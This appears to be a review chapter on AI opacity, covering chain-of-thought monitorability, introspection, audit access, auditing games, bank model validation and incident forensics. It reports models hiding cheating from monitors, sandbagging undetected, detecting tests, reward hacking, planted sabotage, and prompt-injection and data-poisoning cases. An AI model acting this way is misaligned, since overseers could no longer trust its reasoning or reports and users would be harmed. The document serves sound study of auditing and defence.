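The researchers then tested whether the model might have considered the patient's sex only after reasoning about everything else. They took reasoning written without that fact, stopped it once the model had settled on an answer, and inserted the fact there. This produced only about 7 percent of the full effect. The patient's sex must therefore have influenced the answer mostly by shaping the reasoning, although the reasoning didn't mention it as a factor.

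The largest model in these experiments had 31 billion weights, so bigger models may behave differently. The method also can't show which individual diagnoses depended on the patient's sex. But the experiments do show that a model can depend on its reasoning to reach an answer even when that reasoning doesn't reveal what influenced it. Bürger and colleagues expect the reasoning to become informative when the model needs many consecutive steps to process the factor itself. Taking account of a patient's sex or an applicant's name doesn't require many steps, but a complicated plan to sabotage a piece of software is more likely to.

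Barez and colleagues' warning is therefore most important for decisions about people, where a single word in a person's file may decide the outcome. METR's optimism is better founded for long tasks. An experiment could decide between the two views on long tasks by testing behaviour that takes sustained reasoning, giving the model a strong incentive to hide the behaviour, and confirming independently that it occurred.

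### Can models learn to report their own reasons?

Some training can make a model's reasoning more informative. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its reasoning helps another model predict how it would answer altered questions. In a small demonstration with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a single training run on 800 questions raised a score for detecting the influence of hints from 0.47 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect. Both the training and test questions contained planted hints. Zaman and Srivastava worry that such training may only teach models to mention the artificial hints that researchers use. A model could also score well on Bürger and colleagues' measure by claiming that every fact in the file had influenced it.

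Other researchers have tested introspection, a model's ability to report its own internal states. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Morris and colleagues trained versions of GPT-4o to make choices, such as which flat or loan to take, using a random set of weights for features like price. The training examples showed the choices but not the weights. When asked how much each feature mattered, the models gave answers that fairly closely matched the weights they had learned. Further training on accurate reports improved the match, including for choices that the researchers hadn't trained the models to make. This suggests that a model's explanation can contain real information about how it decides, at least when a few stable preferences determine the result.

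A model's reports about what is happening inside it at a given moment are less reliable. For *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Anthropic's Jack Lindsey inserted the activity pattern for a concept into a model and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. It rarely claimed to notice anything when he had inserted nothing, so the correct reports weren't lucky guesses. But because it failed to identify the concept about 80 percent of the time, its reports are a poor source for an investigation. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models could learn to predict their own behaviour better than other models could on simple tasks, but not on more complex ones.

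### Reasoning that became harder to monitor

Training can also make reasoning less informative. Barez and colleagues cite an OpenAI experiment in which researchers rewarded a model for reasoning that looked harmless to an automated monitor. The model learned to write such reasoning while continuing to cheat. OpenAI therefore hides the reasoning from the automated graders that score its models in training, so the models aren't directly rewarded for making it look good. This doesn't protect the reasoning completely, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding the answer can also change the reasoning.

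On 3 September 2026, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra that the new flagship model's monitorability had decreased compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how accurately someone can predict a property of a model's behaviour, usually by reading its reasoning. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. The more detailed system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial".

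When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide what it was doing, so they don't show how often it would do so unprompted. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions, and saw no sign of secret messages in ordinary-looking text. It concluded that developers need auditing methods that don't rely on the chain of thought.

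Another concern is that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times before writing the next word. This lets the model do more work between words, so it may need to write less of it down. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody can read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable.

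## How does opacity limit auditors and model validators?

An auditor who can't rely on a model's written reasoning has to test the model, look inside it or study how its developers built it. The choice depends on how much access the owner allows. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes what auditors can do with each kind of access, and adds a grey-box category for those who can see only some of a model's internal values.

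| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | The system fails or discriminates in the cases tested |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal values, such as the probability of each possible next word | How close the system came to a different output |
| White-box | Also compute gradients, change internal activity and fine-tune the model | What inside the model contributes to a failure, and whether it has abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out |
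| Outside-the-box | Read training data, code, design documents and internal test results | Where a fault came from, and how the developer dealt with known problems |

Casper and colleagues argue that white-box access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. For example, an auditor may want to know whether a chatbot panders to users' political views. Questioning the chatbot could reveal pandering, but no number of good answers would rule it out. The auditor would have better evidence if they couldn't tell from the model's internal activity whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative. Even that wouldn't be proof, because the model might store the information in a form that the auditor's tools can't read.

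### The trained model as the minimum

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, ask what an auditor needs at the very least. They consider four things that an owner could open to inspection:

- The training data can show that a group is missing or over-represented.
- The training procedure shows what the developer rewarded. Around 2017, part of Facebook's feed-ranking system gave emotional reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's own data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had seen that number could have asked about it much earlier.
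- The model's skeleton (its architecture and the way its parts fit together, without the weights) shows what information goes in and what comes out.
- The trained model shows how the system behaves.

The first three don't determine how the system behaves, because developers can produce very different models from the same data, procedure or skeleton. The bank's loan formula, for example, approved an applicant with one set of weights and refused her with another. Cen and Alur therefore consider black-box access to the trained model, which doesn't include its weights, the minimum for a meaningful audit. They compare such an audit to crash-testing a car without inspecting every component.

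This minimum has practical advantages. The company keeps its trade secrets, and the auditor can test the model on cases that haven't come up yet. The auditor can also reuse a test after the developer changes the architecture.

Despite their titles, the two papers agree on a lot. Cen and Alur accept that queries can't reveal developers' intentions and may not show how to correct a fault. The two teams differ mainly in how much they trust black-box results. Cen and Alur write that these results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs for those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

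Casper and colleagues are right to be cautious, because the guarantee holds only if the owner uses the same model that the auditor tested and that model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, behaved well in the staged blackmail scenario partly because it detected that it was being tested.

### Why a failed test doesn't reveal its cause

Suppose an auditor sends a bank's language model 1,000 pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's name. The model refuses noticeably more of the applications with foreign-sounding names. The auditor has shown that the system discriminates, without knowing anything about how it works. But several causes would produce this result:

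- The model may infer a nationality from the name and treat it as a risk. It would then probably also mark down applicants who mention a foreign school.
- A separate fraud filter may react to names that resemble entries on a watch list. It would then affect only people with those names, whatever their nationality.
- The model may handle rare words badly and misread the figures that follow them. It would then also fail people with unusual English names.

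The auditor needs to know which of these is true to say whom else the system treats unfairly and which remedy would work. Deleting names from the form would solve the second and third problems but not the first, because the model could still infer nationality from the school.

More queries can narrow down the causes, but only among those the auditor has thought of. Casper and colleagues add that black-box access doesn't let an auditor study the parts of a system separately, so the auditor may not know that the bank uses a filter. Without a diagnosis, the developer's main option is to train the model on the failed examples, which may not fix the cause.

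A model can also pass a large test and still fail in many other cases. If it handles 3,000 randomly chosen applications without a failure, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that it fails in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 cases, because a model that failed that often would have only about a 5 percent chance of passing the test (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). But a million applications could still include nearly 1,000 failures, and the test result wouldn't help the auditor find them. The estimate assumes that future applications resemble the ones in the test.

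### Who has to prove what

Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, a standard method in statistics. For a rule that a lender must approve two groups at similar rates, the auditor would calculate

g = |approval rate of group 1 − approval rate of group 2| − η

Here η is the largest gap the rule tolerates, and the model complies if g is zero or less. The auditor sees only a sample of decisions, so they have to presume either that the model complies or that it doesn't, and then test whether the evidence is strong enough to overturn that presumption.

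The choice can decide the result. Say the rule tolerates a gap of 0.05, and the auditor tests 100 applicants from each group. The model approves 60 from one group and 50 from the other, a gap of 0.10. The standard error, which measures how much such a gap varies by chance, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.07

The observed gap is only 0.7 standard errors above the limit, and the usual test requires about 1.6. An auditor therefore can't fail the model if they presume compliance, or clear it if they presume a violation. With 10,000 applicants from each group and the same approval rates, the standard error would fall to 0.007 and the violation would be obvious.

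A company that benefits from a presumption of compliance has a reason to hand over as little data as possible. Cen and Alur see this problem in New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers to get an annual bias audit of automated hiring tools. The city's rules call for enough data to make the audit "statistically significant" but don't specify the presumption. A statistical test can give strong grounds for rejecting a presumption but can't confirm one with statistical significance.

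Opacity hardly affects this kind of audit because the law concerns a tool's effects on groups, which an auditor can measure from its outputs. But the audit won't show whether the tool made a mistake in rejecting a particular candidate.

### Games with a planted fault

In a real audit, nobody knows how many faults the auditors missed. Researchers therefore run auditing games, in which one team plants a behaviour in a model and others try to find it.

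Anthropic ran such a game in 2025 with a model that had learned to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded answers, and to conceal this. Three of the four human teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic later gave the task to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent succeeded in 13 percent of attempts, according to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. It tended to fixate on its early guesses. The success rate rose to 42 percent when another program pooled the findings of many attempts.

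Anthropic considers both the interpretability tools and the search of the training data key to winning. This is some evidence for giving auditors outside-the-box access as well as white-box access, although it doesn't show how much each contributed. The researchers also used this game while developing the agent, so the agent's success rate may be inflated.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder task, detecting sandbagging, where a model hides what it can do. At the UK AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models. Some deliberately did badly on certain tests, and the others were harmless but had odd habits that could mislead an examiner. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to tell them apart by reading transcripts, trying prompts and probing the models' internal activity. They then had another 80 person-hours,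 when they could also train the models.

The examiners misclassified most of the models in both phases. Probes were more useful than transcripts but raised false alarms. Training was the most effective method, since training on a single correct example restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. An auditor who only needs to know what a model can do may therefore benefit from being allowed to train it, even if the training doesn't show why it did badly.

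Auditors do better when a model doesn't try to hide what it is doing. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, without wrongly accusing either of the two harmless ones. The researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to conceal their behavior.

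### Which tools help an investigating agent

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare tools on 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right.

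| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many varied passages of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings for the model's own reply | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| A change to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

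The three best tools need no access to the model's internals, but an ordinary chat window doesn't offer these tools. Each uses a second language model to write varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own text for the model to continue, it did no better than with plain chat, and in two thirds of the runs it never used the tool.

White-box tools helped with some models. Sparse autoencoders raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16 on a model that was secretly sceptical of AI regulation, because they showed features related to that subject. On the easiest group of models, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. But on the models trained most robustly not to confess, the tools did 3 to 4 percentage points worse than plain chat.

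The agent often failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that only passed the given tests. The autoencoder showed features related to programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never identified the cheating. The honesty tool did harm because it made models report faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

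The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a more capable investigator might benefit more from the tools. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used Claude Opus 4.8 and still found no benefit. They also studied behaviour that arose naturally instead of planting it. For example, Google's Gemma model misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts. Two of the program's inputs were named "max" and "min" but didn't serve as a maximum and a minimum. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

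Karvonen and colleagues collected thousands of such experiments and asked agents to predict whether a proposed change to a prompt would alter the model's behaviour. Some agents saw only the conversation, and others could also use one of three tools that read the model's internal activity. None of the tools improved the predictions. Their output usually referred to both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely included a causal link between them. The researchers didn't let the agents change the prompt or the internal activity, since that would have given away the answer, so the result doesn't apply to experiments like the Dallas one.

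The Gemma example also shows that queries can sometimes explain why a model made a mistake. The names of the inputs caused the mistake, and an auditor who knows this can predict that "upper" and "lower" will cause it too. The queries don't show why Gemma relies on names, but the auditor may not need to know. Each of these investigations cost about one or two dollars, so an auditor who has found a failure and can rerun the model should probably start with queries.

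Tools that inspect a model's internals should help most when the model's own explanation is missing or false. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pando* by training 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions using hidden rules, each based on up to four of the ten fields on a form. A third of the models explained their rule correctly, a third had no training in explaining it, and a third confidently described a false one. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

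When the explanations were true, asking the model worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were missing or false, methods based on gradients made the predictions 3 to 5 percentage points more accurate. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues explain this with a limit on what any tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

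An agent predicting a model's decision on a new form already has the form, the earlier decisions it has seen and the model's explanation. Even if a tool describes the model in detail, it can't improve the prediction unless its output reveals something more about that decision. Many of the tools mostly showed the form's fields and values, which the agent could already see, and not which of them decided the result.

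Black-box audits, which rely on questioning the model, are weakest when a model's bias does not appear in its reasoning. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of 163 models with planted biases in clinical decisions. Auditors found racial bias most often and age bias least often. Their success with black-box tools correlated strongly (0.79) with how often the bias appeared openly in a model's reasoning.

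*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, likewise concludes that current internal tools don't clearly help investigating agents, though it bases this on work by Karvonen and others. These results weaken the case for white-box access only if its purpose is to read a model's features. Auditors also need the weights to compute gradients and train a model, the internal methods that helped most in *Pando* and the sandbagging game.

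### How a bank checks a model

Validators work inside the organisation, so they can usually see more than an outside auditor. In banks and insurance companies, they check a model before anyone relies on it and again while it is in use. They ask whether the model is conceptually sound, meaning that its design, inputs and assumptions suit its purpose and have evidence behind them. For the loan formula, a validator would ask why a euro of debt counts twice as much as a euro of income, and whether the training data include people like the bank's current applicants.

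Back-testing compares predictions with what happened later. If a model predicts that 4 percent of 5,000 borrowers will default, the bank should expect about 200 defaults. If borrowers default independently of one another, random variation will usually be no more than about 28 defaults in either direction. If 260 default, the model is probably too optimistic, or the economy has changed. Back-testing can't show whether the bank was right to refuse someone, because the bank never learns whether that person would have repaid.

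A challenger model is a second model that validators build for the same task. They look at cases where the two models disagree and try to find out which is right. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both may have learned the same mistake from the same data.

In a sensitivity analysis, validators change the inputs and watch the output. Changing one input at a time can mislead them. The strict lender described earlier refuses anyone with either late payments or high debt. If an applicant has both, removing only one doesn't change the decision, so a validator might wrongly conclude that neither matters.

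All of these methods work less well when the bank buys access to a language model:

| Step | What goes wrong with a purchased language model |
|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | The vendor seldom discloses the training data or design choices, and validators can't read a purpose into billions of weights |
| Back-testing | A summary or a letter makes no prediction that later events could confirm, and the vendor may replace the model before results come in |
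| Challenger model | The bank can buy a second language model, but it may have learned from much of the same text |
| Sensitivity analysis | There is no fixed list of inputs to vary, and the same prompt can produce different answers |

Validators can still test the bank's particular use of the model. If it extracts incomes from payslips, they can compare its answers with human-checked figures. They can also ask the vendor to keep the version fixed and give notice before changing it. These tests show how well the model does one job, but they don't establish that its design is sound.

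### What supervisors now expect

For fifteen years, American banks followed the supervisory guidance SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, three banking regulators, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC, jointly replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the regulators also withdrew older documents, including the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

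The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to Mondaq's *Validating Models Under SR 26-2*, banks should still validate and monitor their models and oversee vendors, but concentrate on the models that matter most. How much a model matters depends on how much business relies on it and what the bank uses it for.

Banking regulators' new guidance on model risk excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", as quoted in American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026). It still covers other AI models, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026). The guidance therefore covers a neural network that scores loan applications but not a language model that reads the applicant's letter, even though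 the language model is harder to validate.

The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026, when it issued a framework for its examiners on generative AI and agents, which it calls "Super Intelligence". The OCC (2026) lists testing, vendor risk, independent challenge and auditability among the subjects for examiners to consider. But the framework creates no new requirements for banks, as the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes.

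Guideline E-23, from Canada's financial supervisor, OSFI, takes effect in 2027. It applies to insurers as well as banks and covers AI and machine learning. *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), suggests that supervisors could accept a less explainable model if it performs better and the institution has adequate safeguards.

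### Could outcome tests replace explanations?

Validators might not need an explanation of a model if tests of its results were good enough. Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder because trials have shown that it helps, although nobody fully understands how it works. By the same reasoning, a hospital should be free to use an opaque model that has passed equally good trials, and an explanation that might be false would add little.

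The comparison is reasonable for some systems. A model that looks for fractures in X-rays makes thousands of similar judgements, and later examinations reveal many of its mistakes. The hospital can also keep the weights and settings unchanged after the trial.

Testing in trials, as with drugs, works less well for a chatbot or an AI agent. A drug contains the same compound after its trial, but a vendor can replace a language model overnight. Some language models can also recognise that they are being tested and act differently, which a drug can't do. And many people search for prompts that defeat a chatbot's safeguards, whereas nobody alters an illness to make a drug fail.

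Testers also struggle to rule out rare disasters. To be 95 percent confident that an agent causes a disaster in fewer than one in a million tasks, they would have to run about three million realistic tasks without one. If each task takes an hour, that is more than 340 years of running time. Testers can run many copies at once, but they would still have to make the tasks realistic and check the results.

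Besides reviewing trials, drug regulators inspect factories, check manufacturing records and collect reports of side effects after approval. The closest equivalents for AI are outside-the-box access and continued monitoring. The comparison with medicines therefore supports using some opaque models, but only if they meet stricter conditions than a good test score.

### What evaluators of frontier models receive

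Outside evaluators of the most capable models have usually had little access to them. Casper and colleagues reviewed the public record in 2024 and found that developers had given external auditors mainly black-box access and limited documentation.

Some evaluators have since received more access. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in early summer 2025 with some external safeguards switched off. Switching these off helps evaluators tell whether good behaviour comes from the model or from a filter around it. But these evaluators were competitors, and the models were already in public use.

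In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to embed outside evaluators. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to doing so, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Evaluators who work on a company's premises can examine a model without taking the weights away. Casper and colleagues recommend this arrangement and compare it to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 experts who visit facilities. They also suggest a remote service that would let auditors run any analysis without copying the weights. Such a service is hard to secure because some results, such as the weights multiplied by the model's internal activity, could let someone reconstruct the model.

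An embedded evaluator who can only query the model still has black-box access. To find the cause of a failure, evaluators may also need permission to fine-tune the model, search its training data and read the company's own test results.

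## How do investigators work out why a system caused harm?

An investigator starts with one event that has already happened, while an auditor can choose which cases to test. Suppose a bank's AI agent moves a customer's savings into a worthless investment. The customer wants the money back, the bank wants to prevent a repeat, and a court may have to decide who was at fault. All three depend on records made at the time, because the agent may act differently if given the same request again.

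### The records an investigator needs

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods that aviation and other safety-critical industries use to study accidents. They sort the possible causes into three groups:

- System factors stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the training methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code that passes text between the model, its tools and the user.
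- Contextual factors belong to the occasion. They include the task, the tools the agent could use and the information it found.
- Cognitive errors are mistakes in the agent's behaviour, such as overlooking a document, misunderstanding it, choosing a bad plan or carrying out a good plan badly. The term doesn't imply that agents think as people do.

One incident can have causes in every group. If the agent bought the investment because a web page contained hidden instructions, the page is a contextual factor and the lack of a filter for such instructions is a system factor. The agent's failure to distinguish the page's instructions from the customer's is a cognitive error. The bank could block the page, and the developer could add a filter.

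Investigators need several kinds of records to find out which causes contributed to the harm. Most of the kinds listed in the table come from Ezell and colleagues.

| Record | What it can help to settle |
|---|---|
| Everything the model received: system prompt, user's request, retrieved documents | Whether someone planted an instruction, or the agent lacked a fact it needed |
| Model version and change log | Whether the behaviour began with an update |
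| Random settings | Whether anyone can run the case again under the same conditions |
| Tool calls, with results and errors | Whether the agent acted on a false or missing answer |
| Inputs and outputs of filters and other scaffolding | Whether a safeguard failed or never ran |
| The model's reasoning text | What plan the agent wrote down, which may not be the whole reason for what it did |
| Timestamps and session identifiers | In what order things happened, and which entries belong together |

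A conversation alone can be misleading. Ezell and colleagues imagine a customer service agent that looks up people's past orders before advising them. When the ordering system rejects a request because the agent has made too many, the agent gives generic advice. Someone who reads only the conversation sees an agent giving poor advice, but the tool log shows that the agent never received the customer's order history.

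The cause can also lie in the system prompt. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. An investigator could find this change by comparing the prompt before and after it, but not by examining the model's weights.

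Public information about an incident often doesn't reveal the cause. In 2025 researchers reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data, even if the user did nothing. Ezell and colleagues could tell from the published accounts that Copilot's filters had missed both the malicious email and the harmful output, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Microsoft has repaired the flaw, but outsiders would need the logs, the reasoning text and the documentation of the repair to judge whether it fixed the cause.

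Developers don't keep such records forever. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt for no storage at all. The logs could therefore be gone by the time a customer notices the worthless investment on a quarterly statement. Because logs also contain a lot of private information, Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for a limited period, extend it for risky uses such as financial decisions, publish only redacted extracts, and give investigators the rest on request.

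### Following data from one organisation to another

The bank's logs may be complete and still not reveal the mistake. Suppose the refused loan applicant's debt of 2 came from a credit agency that had confused her with someone else. The bank can show that its formula received a debt of 2 and calculated correctly, but only the agency's records can show how the agency got that figure.

*Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) proposes recording the inputs that led to a decision, the effects that followed, and the organisations that handled the data. In one of its examples, a sensor feeds a model that makes predictions, a program stores the predictions, and another program passes them to a second model, which triggers an action. A different company might run each part. If the sensor is faulty, the second model may have responded sensibly to false information, and investigators won't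 find the fault by studying that model.

An investigator with these records can work backwards to the component where the fault arose and examine it. If the component is a machine learning model, the investigator looks at its training data and how its developers built it. Provenance helps investigators decide which model to explain, and whether they need to explain a model at all.

There are two ways to collect the records. Programmers can write code that logs particular events, but it will miss any they didn't think of. The operating system can also record every movement of data between programs. This misses less, but it produces a huge volume of records and covers only the machines it runs on. Singh and colleagues expect that most systems will need both, plus staff notes on things no computer can observe, such as what an employee intended.

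They also point out that an organisation has a conflict of interest, because it may be legally liable for what its own records reveal. Honest organisations have a reason to keep good records, since these can show that the fault lay elsewhere. But an investigator still needs some assurance that nobody has edited the records, for example from secure logs that expose later changes.

### One incident, three investigators

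Investigators can reach more or less of this evidence depending on who they are. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, illustrate this with an invented case. A financial advice firm uses an assistant built on another company's language model. The assistant has a system prompt, a searchable document store, the customers' past conversations, and a transaction tool guarded by policy checks. Over several weeks it starts to steer clients towards a fraudulent product, and it eventually makes an unauthorised transaction.

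Someone may have slipped bad examples into the data used to fine-tune the model, or planted a false document in the store. A customer's message may have contained hidden instructions. The provider may have changed the model, or the policy checks may have been too weak. The model may also have given harmful advice without anyone attacking the system.

| Investigator | Evidence it can reach | What it concludes | Confidence |
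|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights, fine-tuning data, training settings | Poisoned fine-tuning examples led to the steering | High |
| Advice firm | Logs, prompts, document store, tool calls, policy checks | The suspect document doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself, and the checks ran as configured | Medium |
| Regulator | Reported outputs, version labels, whatever the others hand over | The assistant behaved harmfully again and again, but the cause could be in the model or in its inputs | Low |

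The provider has updated the model by the time the regulator arrives, so the regulator can train a substitute to imitate the recorded outputs and study that instead. But, as Rudin's objection to substitute models implies, the substitute won't show whether the original learned the bias from poisoned examples or picked it up from a document.

The provider's "high" rating seems generous. It rests on training-data attribution, which Li, Zhao and colleagues found unreliable for large language models. Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves say such methods give indications, not automatic proof. The provider would have a stronger case if it fine-tuned the model again without the suspect examples and the steering stopped. The firm and the regulator would also have to take the provider's word for the result, even though the finding concerns its own data.

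If the firm finds that its policy checks ran as configured and an unauthorised transaction still went through, the configuration probably allowed too much. The firm can learn this from its own records and correct the configuration, even if it never finds out why the model recommended the product.

### Which evidence disappears first

Investigators of computer crime collect the evidence that will vanish soonest before they turn to anything durable. They call this ranking the order of volatility. For an ordinary computer it runs from the processor and memory to disks and archives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a version for AI systems:

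| | Evidence | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model's internal activity in the memory of the AI chips | Until the chips overwrite it, perhaps within the same request |
| 2 | The full text the model received | Until the request ends, unless someone logs it |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Moments, unless someone is already capturing them |
| 4 | The server's working memory | Until the program stops or reuses it |
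| 5 | Logs | As long as the operator keeps them, if it switched logging on |
| 6 | The document store | Until someone adds, removes or reindexes documents |
| 7 | Records of the agent's actions, and its stored memory | As long as the software keeps them |
| 8 | Weights | Stable, but usually only the provider has them |
| 9 | Training data and the history of the model's development | Very stable, but rarely available outside the developer |

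The ranking is based on how soon evidence is likely to disappear, not how useful it is. The training data may explain the steering best, but it will probably still exist next month. The text the model received an hour ago may be gone by then.

The firm that first notices the harm usually has better access to short-lived evidence, such as the details of a request, than to durable evidence, such as the training data. It can save the details of a request only if it had set up logging before the request ran. The developer has the training data and may not have to share it. So an investigation can fail because of a choice someone made when setting up the system. The EU's AI Act will remove part of this choice by requiring some high-risk systems to keep logs.

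Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe their scheme as a first attempt, and nobody has yet tested it on a large set of real investigations.

### Why running the case again may fail

Complete logs show what the system did, and investigators replay a case, meaning they run it again, to find out why. They might remove the suspect document and see whether the assistant still recommends the fraudulent product. Replaying the bank's loan formula is easy because the same figures, weights and threshold always give −0.5, but a language model can give a different result even when nothing in the replay has changed.

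A replay may not reproduce a harmful decision, partly because of sampling. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the software usually picks one at random. Each word becomes part of the input for the next, so a different choice early on can lead to a different final decision. If an agent makes a harmful transaction in 5 percent of runs, there is a 36 percent chance that it won't appear in 20 replays (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). The investigator would need 59 replays for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Investigators can therefore use replays to estimate how often something happens under certain conditions, but that is weaker evidence about the run they are investigating.

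Operators can switch off the random choice and always take the most probable word. The results can still vary, because computers round numbers and the order in which they add them affects the rounding. For example, a computer that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Real computers keep more digits, but they have the same problem.

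A server handles many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. Because the computer rounds as it adds, a different order can give slightly different results. These differences matter only when two candidates for the next word are almost equally probable, but this can happen at many points in a long answer, and one changed word can alter the rest. An investigator who sends the same prompt with the same settings at a quieter time of day may therefore get a different answer.

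The system may have changed since the incident. The provider may have updated the model, perhaps without changing its version label. The replay also starts from different information if an employee has deleted the false document or a price service now returns today's price.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, show how unstable whole agent runs can be. They collected 78 runs in which an agent had failed a task that it usually failed, and 65 in which an agent had succeeded. They restarted each run five times from its first irreversible action, which they left unchanged. For 16 of the 78 failures, the agent succeeded in at least two of the five replays. For 24 of the 65 successes, it failed in at least two. An investigator who replayed one of those runs only once could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

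Each source of variation has its own remedy, and each remedy costs something:

- For sampling, the operator can record the seed, the number that determines the random choices. This costs almost nothing, but it helps only if the provider lets users set the seed. Otherwise investigators have to repeat the run many times and pay for every repeat.
- For rounding, engineers can make the server add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. The server then can't always use its fastest method, so answers take longer.
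- For model updates, someone has to keep the old weights and the software that ran them, which only the provider can do for a closed model.
- For changing documents and tools, the operator has to save dated copies, which take up space and may contain personal data.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun also want a way to prove which model version, settings and documents produced a given output. Cryptographic commitments like those Kroll and colleagues proposed could provide part of that proof. Without such proof, a regulator who tests a closed model has to assume that it is the same one that caused the harm.

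### Testing a diagnosis by acting on it

To find the mistake in an AI agent's long run, investigators increasingly ask another AI model, since few people want to read hundreds of steps. Researchers have usually graded these diagnoses by comparing them with a label, the step that a person or another model had marked as decisive. Canale and Soulis object that labels are matters of judgement and easy to game. They cite Naagarajan and Streif, who found that always naming the last step would match the label 67 to 96 percent of the time on existing tests.

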